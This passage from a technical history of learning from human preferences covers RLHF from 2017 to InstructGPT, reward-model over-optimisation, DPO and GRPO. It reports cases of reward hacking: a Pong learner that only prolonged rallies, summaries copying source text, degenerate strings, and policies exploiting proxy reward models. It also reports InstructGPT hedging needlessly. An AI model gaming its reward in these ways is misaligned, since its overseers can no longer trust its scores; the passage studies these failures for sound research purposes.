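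The person can also call a pair a tie, which counts as half a choice for each clip, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.

The reward model is a neural network that gives a predicted reward r̂ for each step, based on what the learner observed and did. Let R1 and R2 be the sums of r̂ over the steps of the two clips. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

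P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards as scores. If both clips last 20 steps, and the reward model predicts an average reward of 0.10 per step in the first and 0.05 in the second, then R1 is 2.0, R2 is 1.0, and P is 0.73.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted this figure for human error. They assumed that in 10% of comparisons the person answers at random, which changes the probability to

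P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

or 0.71 in the example. Training minimises −ln P′ when the person picks clip 1 and −ln(1 − P′) when the person picks clip 2. The loss is 0.35 in the first case and 1.23 in the second, so an unexpected answer changes the model more.

The allowance for error matters most when one clip is obviously better. If R1 exceeds R2 by 8 and the person presses the wrong key, the plain Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a probability close to zero. The gradient reducing the difference between R1 and R2 then has a size of 0.9997, close to its maximum of 1. With the allowance, its size is only 0.006, because the answer is probably a slip. Tesauro's squared error had also limited the effect of such mistakes. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had dealt with the expert's mistakes and lapses of interest before 2017 in *Interactive Robot Education*.

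If the person picks clip 1, training raises the predicted reward of all 20 of its steps equally and lowers that of all the steps in clip 2, because the formula uses only the sums. One comparison therefore can't show which moment made a clip better. The model can learn that only from many clips, much as Williams's method for sequences needs many attempts to identify the useful actions.

Adding up the rewards also requires raters to judge only what they see happen in the clip, as they were instructed to do. If a clip of the table-tennis game Pong ends just before the ball passes the learner's paddle, the lost point shouldn't count against that clip, because it belongs to the next one. Tesauro had picked each backgammon move for its effect on the rest of the game, so his network learned values. The 2017 model instead learns rewards, and reinforcement learning then finds which actions lead to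 more of them later. A rater who looks ahead gives answers that mix rewards with values.

The program uses an ensemble of three reward models to choose its questions. Each trains on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward is the average of their normalised predictions. The program draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person those on which the models' predictions differ most. If the models predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 that the person will prefer clip 1, the person's answer will probably be more useful than if all three predict 0.8. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks choosing questions at random worked better.

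In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), the policy learns from a reward that changes as the reward model improves. The paper therefore used policy gradient methods, which had already worked with changing rewards. It used a modern actor-critic method for Atari games and trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO, for simulated robots.

The standard robot simulations stop when the robot falls over, and the standard Atari set-up signals the loss of a life. A learner can infer part of the goal from these signals without any reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore turned each task into one continuous run and covered the score on the Atari screen, so that human answers were the only guide to the goal.

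### What 700 and 5,500 comparisons achieved

The tasks in the main tests had a known reward function or game score, which the researchers could use to measure the learner's success but never gave to the learner. They also ran each test with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, to separate the method's faults from those of the raters.

| Task | Source of answers | Result, compared with training on the true reward |
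|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | people, 700 answers per task | nearly as good |
| Pong and BeamRider | program, 3,300 answers | as good or close |
| Seaquest | program | nearly as good in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | program | much improved, but never as good |
| Q*bert | people, 5,500 answers | failed to finish the first level |
| Enduro | people, 5,500 answers | better |

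The robot tasks included a version of pole balancing, and the others mostly involved moving a simulated body forward as fast as possible. In these tasks, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. In the Atari games, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves were the raters for two of the robot tasks, so small differences mean little.

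Human error is unlikely to explain the failures in Space Invaders and Breakout, because the program that answered the comparisons made no errors. In Q*bert, the program's answers eventually brought the learner close to the level it reached with the true reward, but human answers did not. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Q*bert confuse people.

A reward learned from human judgments sometimes worked better than the true reward. In Enduro, a racing game, the score rewards passing other cars, which a beginner hardly ever does by chance. Raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so the learner could earn reward before it managed to pass one. Robots also did slightly better with a reward model trained on 1,400 answers from the program, rather than from human raters, than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the model also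 rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a success, which is part of what a critic does.

Raters in the experiment took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed only half an hour to five hours of human time. In an Atari game, 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 of about 50 million steps of play, or roughly half a percent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for the raters, at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit.

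They also tested whether comparisons are better than scores, as Tesauro had argued. They trained a reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. For the robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Clips were also much more useful than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons.

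### A backflip

Learning from comparisons is most useful when nobody has a reward function, and three further tests covered this case. In the best known, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, the learner in Enduro kept level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this.

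The researchers made the comparisons themselves in all three tests. These tests had no true reward to measure the results against, as the other tasks did, so the evidence is a set of videos. Relying on videos is a small weakness for a backflip, which anyone can recognise, but it would be a bigger one for behaviour that people find hard to judge by watching.

### A reward model fitted only once

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and trained the reward model on them. In Pong, this sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

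The program supplied the answers in this test, so they contained no human mistakes, but the reward model still lacked the right examples. A beginner at Pong plays almost at random and presumably loses most points, so early clips show very little winning. Christiano and colleagues found that the model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy then maximised that part. A learner with this reward is much like the pole-balancing controller, which could gain only by avoiding failure. That was the controller's whole task, whereas a Pong player also has to score.

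When the comparisons continue during training, the clips come from the current policy. If the policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, a rater will probably see this and can mark the behaviour down. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training, so their program kept requesting comparisons, with many at first and fewer later. In the Atari games, it trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons to give enough weight to new behaviour. Researchers later measured how the gap between predicted and true reward grows when language models train against a fixed reward model.

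This protection depends on the raters noticing the problem. They see clips of only a second or two, so they can't correct faulty behaviour that looks good in a clip.

### Inherited or found again

The 2017 paper's formula, the Bradley-Terry model, came from statistics and psychology, as its bibliography documents. Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, Luce's book on choice, related 1957 work by the psychologist Roger Shepard, and Arpad Elo's 1978 book on chess ratings. They explain that a difference in predicted reward plays the same role as a difference in Elo points between two players.

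The reinforcement learning half of the method also descends from older research, though mostly through later work. For their algorithms, Christiano and colleagues cite papers from 2015 and 2016 in the tradition of actor-critic methods and policy gradients. Earlier papers on preferences cite older work. Cheng and colleagues, for example, cite the 1983 pole-balancing article, Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal differences, Watkins and Dayan's *Q-Learning* and Williams's REINFORCE paper. Some of the same people were also involved. Peter Stone worked on both Cobot and TAMER, and Sutton co-authored a 2011 study, cited in the 2017 paper, in which a person trained a prosthesis controller through actor-critic learning.

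Christiano and colleagues don't cite the 1980s work on learning from choices. Their bibliography omits Tesauro, Utgoff, McFadden and Rust, and lists nothing dated between Elo's 1978 book and Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* and the articles by Cheng and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues don't mention these four researchers either, and they don't cite Bradley and Terry.

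Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues came closest to comparison training in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), the longer journal version of Cheng and colleagues' work. They proposed learning from the symbols chess writers use to mark good moves and blunders, and complained that the chess programs modelled on TD-Gammon had ignored this human feedback entirely. They cite two of Tesauro's papers, but only for TD-Gammon. They don't mention his networks trained by comparisons, which one of the two papers, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, also covers.

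Akrour and colleagues cite a 2008 paper on learning from "discrete choice data", the economists' term for records like those of McFadden's commuters. Economic ideas may have reached the field indirectly through such papers, but nothing in these bibliographies shows that anyone working on reinforcement learning from preferences had read McFadden or Rust.

Researchers after 2010 seem to have independently rediscovered some of what Tesauro and Rust had done in the late 1980s. This is the most likely explanation for why five papers from four groups consistently lack citations to that work, although the researchers could have learned the ideas from textbooks or conversation.

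The 2017 method used comparisons for a different purpose than Utgoff and Clouse's combined program had. In the earlier program, preferences and temporal differences trained the same evaluation function, and the goal of the puzzle provided an outside check. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning to train the policy. When Hopper learned to do a backflip, no outside result could show that the reward model was wrong, and the only way to correct it was to ask for more comparisons.

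## Language models trained on human comparisons, 2019 to 2022

A language model first learns only to predict the next word of existing text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments, presumably because such assignments often come in lists. People can recognise a helpful answer more easily than they can define one, as with a backflip.

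Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI applied the 2017 method to text in three projects. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, worked on all of them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a wide range of requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. All three projects paid people, known as labellers, to judge the texts.

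| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained by reinforcement learning | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Source of labellers | Scale AI | Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | about 40 people from Upwork and Scale AI |
| Judgments | best of four texts: 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 comparisons of two summaries | rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts |
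| Agreement between two labellers | 38% on positive style, 46% on Reddit summaries | 72% | 73% |
| Agreement by chance | 25% | 50% | 50% |

### Text as a reinforcement learning problem

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which for GPT-2 is one of 50,257 in its vocabulary. When the answer is complete, the reward model gives it a single score. This score is not discounted, so a long answer does not get a smaller reward for being scored later.

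Learning from a single score at the end is much simpler for a language model than it was for the pole-balancing controller. The controller had no model of the laws of motion, so it had to learn what each push would lead to. When a language model acts, the result is known exactly, because it is the same text with one more token. Nothing in the outside world responds while the model is writing. The next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer, so a bad answer doesn't make the next task harder, whereas a bad push could leave the cart in a worse position for many steps.

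The whole answer can therefore count as one action with one immediate reward. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after the slot machines that Sutton also used as an example. The learner doesn't have to weigh present against future rewards, and Williams's rule for sequences would in principle be enough. All three projects still used PPO with a critic, which predicts the final score from the unfinished text and so helps determine which tokens raised or lowered that score.

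Text generation is harder than pole balancing in that there are far more options to choose from. The controller had two possible pushes, while there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a good continuation, but the policy starts as a language model that already writes plausible text, so many of its first attempts are worth judging.

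A system that treats every prompt as a fresh start can't learn to plan for how its answers affect what the user says next.

### Choosing the best of four

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers an excerpt from a book with four continuations and asked for the happiest one, or the most vividly descriptive one. The reward model gives each continuation y of an excerpt x a score r(x,y), and the probability that a labeller picks continuation b is

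P(b) = exp(r(x,y_b)) / Σ exp(r(x,y_i))

This is McFadden's conditional logit model, with four texts in place of the car, the bus and the train. The paper cites no economists or psychologists, but by its own account it follows the 2017 paper, which used the same formula for two clips instead of four texts. The formula therefore probably came from Bradley and Terry through that paper, not from McFadden.

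In an earlier version, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as they got used to the model's changing output. Tesauro had given up numerical scores for similar reasons.

After training on 5,000 choices, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices did not improve the results.

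The summaries were less successful. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source text even better. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that some labellers just checked for copying because it was quick. The training had worked as designed, but the labellers' choices didn't match what the researchers meant by a good summary.

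### The KL penalty

A reward model trained on ordinary text gives unreliable scores to text that is very different. In one test, the reward came from an automatic classifier of positive reviews, and a model free to do anything for a high score wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty, an idea they took from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue:

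R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β ln[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the answers of the model being trained is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty also keeps the model from producing the same few answers every time.

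Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. If a summary has 36 tokens and the trained model makes each one about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm for each token is 0.5 and the total is 18. The penalty is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. If the reward model scores the summary at 2.0, the penalised reward is 1.1. A plainer summary with a score of 1.6 and a total of 4 has a penalty of 0.2 and a penalised reward of 1.4, so training favours the plainer one. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model reached a divergence of 18 nats, the same as the first summary's total.

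The policy with the highest average penalised reward has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the average penalised reward of any policy π equals β ln Z minus β times its KL divergence from π*, and that divergence is zero only when π is π*. The arbitrary zero of the scores does no harm here, because a constant in every score cancels out through Z.

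The formula also shows how strongly training can amplify a preference. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two summaries, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher, so people should prefer it in 73% of comparisons. With β at 0.05, the best policy is e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely to write that summary as the other. PPO doesn't fully reach this policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that it still fell significantly short after two million attempts, though longer training closed most of the gap.

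A programming mistake that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty showed what the penalty contributes. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both signs reversed, the text stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward the lowest scores. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else while the researchers were asleep. Samuel had predicted in 1959 that reversing the sign of his fixed term would make his program steadily better at losing.

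### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the labellers, training them, answering their questions in a chat room, giving them regular feedback and dismissing the weakest. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post. This exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, because constant collection had made quality hard to check. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

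The results were much better. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own in 61% of cases. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model it was about 70%, or about 65% after adjusting for its summaries being longer than the human ones. This model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts.

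The larger reward model was sensitive to important details. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only about two thirds of the time, while people preferred that version about three quarters of the time.

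The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't spend as many on writing example summaries for the imitation method.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from OpenAI's customers and from the labellers themselves, and trained the model in three steps:

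1. Labellers write answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. The result is both the starting policy and the reference model for the KL penalty.
2. Labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learns to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trains the policy on about 31,000 prompts to earn the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, with β at 0.02.

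Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. For each prompt, the reward model minimises the average of

−ln σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

over all the pairs, where y_w is the better answer, y_l the worse one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. Unlike the 2017 method, this one makes no allowance for labellers' slips.

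The 36 comparisons from one ranking are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model trained on each answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data and overfit. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

PPO also made the model worse at some standard reading and translation tests, a side effect the researchers call an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text, which worked better than raising β.

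Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. It also won about 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on demonstrations, so the rankings and reinforcement learning improved the answers beyond what imitation had achieved. In tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no clear improvement in social bias. The largest model's additional training used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

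GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so comparing it with the small model shows how much of its ability went unused with ordinary prompts, not that the small model knew more. The comparison also depends on the instructions given to labellers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the largest InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

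### How well the reward model predicted people

The InstructGPT reward model predicted the preferences of the labellers who had trained it with 72% accuracy and those of other labellers with 70% accuracy, so it had learned more than the habits of a few individuals. Lambert and colleagues give an accuracy range of roughly 60% to 75% for reward models of this period.

No model could reach 100% accuracy, because labellers disagree with one another. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, the highest possible accuracy depends on how their disagreements are spread across the pairs of answers. If every pair splits labellers in the same proportion, the split must be about 84 to 16, and a model that always picks the majority's choice is right 84% of the time. If instead all labellers agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, even a perfect model is right only 73% of the time. The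 InstructGPT reward model's accuracy was therefore between almost zero and about 12 points below the highest possible.

Stiennon and colleagues found that, for summaries, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

A reward model also has to be accurate on more than typical answers, because reinforcement learning searches for the answers with the highest scores, and these may be the ones the model has overrated.

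### When a higher score means a worse answer

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the policies moved away from the reference, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less, while the preference predicted by the reward model stayed high. For the policies furthest from the reference, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

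Measuring this precisely with people would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers for the proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

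They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. This requires no training, and its KL divergence from the original model is known to be ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

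reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and on the proxy, and this β is not the price in the KL penalty. The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
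|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises all the way down the table because picking from more answers can only raise the highest score. But the chosen answers get worse once there are more than about 150 to pick from. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it.

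One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, scoring it 0.23, while the gold model gave it 0.48. It picked a muddled description of a tornado from a hundred answers, scoring it 0.90, while the gold model gave it −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve, though, and from 30,000 answers the proxy picked one about potholes that the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

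Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If they vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The gain is half what the proxy predicts, but it never becomes a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

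Larger proxies did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

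Collecting new comparisons from the current policy should help more. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. This supports the advice from 2017 to keep people involved throughout training, although the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also fitted the same curve to methods that train no separate reward model.

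Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so someone who knows only these comparisons can't expect to do better than the best of 2M draws. By this reasoning, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula also suggests a limit to training, since a divergence much greater than ln M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

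This theory assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer, which is plainly false for real reward models. Even so, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the judgments, so these experiments, like those of 2022, measure how well one model learns to predict another model's judgments, not people's.

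### Costs, rewards and preferences

For the pole-balancing controller, more reward was always better because it meant a longer balance, but with a reward model, more reward is better only up to a point. Lambert and colleagues trace such problems to the history of RLHF. RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as the same kind of thing, although each rests on different assumptions. In control theory, a cost measures something like the energy a machine uses, and a best solution exists. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a fixed function of the state and the action. Preferences drift over time, differ between people and depend on how the options appear on the screen, and nobody knows what answer would satisfy them best. RLHF nevertheless optimises preferences with algorithms developed for costs and rewards.

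The evidence on drift is fairly reassuring for simple tasks. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their labellers' standards might shift, so they included the same type of comparison in most batches, and the results stayed about the same. But their labellers were trained workers who followed written criteria for summaries. The check doesn't cover users whose opinions change because of what the system tells them, as Bob's did in the conspiracy theory example.

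Conflict between people is a bigger problem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent one person's preferences if those preferences are consistent enough. Lambert and colleagues point out that for groups, theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others show that no method of combining preferences can meet every reasonable standard of fairness. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons combines their preferences, so this limit applies to it. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so they usually couldn't tell a careless judgement from a real difference of opinion. Optimisation makes the conflict matter more. If 73% of people prefer one kind of answer and the policy comes close to the optimum for a small β, the other 27% will almost never see the kind they prefer.

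The labellers were also following instructions, not just expressing their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The labellers therefore judged the finished model by different priorities from those the reward model had learned.

One can reply that the reward model is only a training signal. Lambert and colleagues say they use the term "reward model" because it is a target for optimisation and not an accurate picture of human values. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a preference has a size, as long as people like the trained model better. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that they could train a model to suit a specific group of people for a specific purpose. The reward model also doesn't change while PPO is running, so the algorithm has the fixed reward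 function it needs.

Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as those who had. This is a good answer to the objection that the scores don't measure anything real, because the result doesn't depend on any theory of what the scores mean. Over-optimisation is also manageable if developers check the model's outputs with people and stop training in time.

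The reply is weaker where the test relies on the same kind of judgment as the training. The labellers of 2019 preferred copied sentences to human summaries 96% of the time, which would have counted as a success if the researchers hadn't looked at the summaries. Stiennon's team could correct this by training labellers to agree with the researchers, because the researchers knew what they wanted from a summary. For a disputed moral or political question, there is no group whose judgment everyone would accept as the standard. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, the judgments of labellers from that minority should perhaps count for more than those of other labellers. Someone has to decide how much weight each person should have before training the reward model, because the comparisons can't determine it.

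## Language model training since 2023: direct preference optimisation and checkable rewards

InstructGPT's developers fitted a reward model to human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise the reward model's score. From 2023 on, developers found ways to use human comparisons and reinforcement learning separately. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Another method keeps reinforcement learning but takes the reward from a program that checks the answer.

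### Comparisons without a reward model

The PPO loop takes a lot of computation and memory because it usually keeps four large models running at once (the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model), and the policy has to write new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced this loop with one loss function on a fixed set of comparisons, a method known as DPO.

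They began with the familiar formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here ρ is again the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x,y) = β ln[ π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β ln Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels:

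r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β ln[ π*(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ] − β ln[ π*(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) ]

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and fitted it by maximum likelihood. The loss for one comparison is

−ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function. This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the language model's own probabilities supply the scores.

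In the following example β is 0.1, and the first two rows give the logarithm of each answer's probability.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Model being trained | −36 | −43 |
| Implied reward | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |

The implied rewards differ by 0.9, so the model in effect predicts that people will choose the preferred answer 71% of the time, and the loss is 0.34. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so both implied rewards are zero, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

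Each update raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrong the model's ranking is. The weight is 0.29 in the example, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, and would be 0.71 if the implied rewards were 0.9 apart in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

DPO is possible because adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which responses are preferred. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written in terms of a policy after shifting it by a constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore, in principle, represent any preferences that a separate reward model could.

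But this loss too depends only on a difference, so it doesn't change when the log probabilities of both answers fall by the same amount. Suppose the trained model's log probabilities were −42 and −49 instead of −36 and −43. The implied rewards would be −0.2 and −1.1, and the loss would still be 0.34, although the preferred answer would be only about a seventh as likely as it was under the reference model. The lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody compared. Researchers have since seen this happen in real training runs.

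In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to simpler implementation and more stable training. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a related method from 2024, uses prospect theory's idea of valuing gains and losses relative to a reference point. It needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

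### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Training a model by DPO on a fixed set of comparisons provides no human feedback on the new answers it learns to write. The comparisons usually cover answers from the starting model, and training moves the model away from those answers. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem with Pong in 2017.

Developers can avoid it by having the current model write new pairs of answers, which a person or a program then judges. In 2025 Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared this online DPO with ordinary DPO, which uses fixed answers, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method described below. They tested the methods on open-ended instructions and on mathematics problems with known answers. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both clearly beat ordinary DPO. A version that refreshed the answers only from time to time did as well as the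 fully online one. So the choice of loss function seems to matter less than whether the model learns from its own recent attempts.

Fixed comparisons are still useful as an intermediate training step that takes little compute. Olmo 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, was trained first by imitation, then by DPO, and finally by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For much of the DPO stage, its developers paired an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model and treated the first as preferred, without asking a judge to compare them. DPO therefore applied the Bradley-Terry model to preferences that the developers had assumed.

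### The group baseline

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against a set of tests. Training a model on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This resembles the training of the pole-balancing controller, because people write a rule once and a computer applies it to every attempt.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. By October 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) had described GRPO and its variants as a standard part of training language models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose the model writes four answers, and the checking program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and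 subtracting it from each reward leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here also 0.5, to get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far each probability can profitably move, but at the first update on new data the limit has no effect, and the update is

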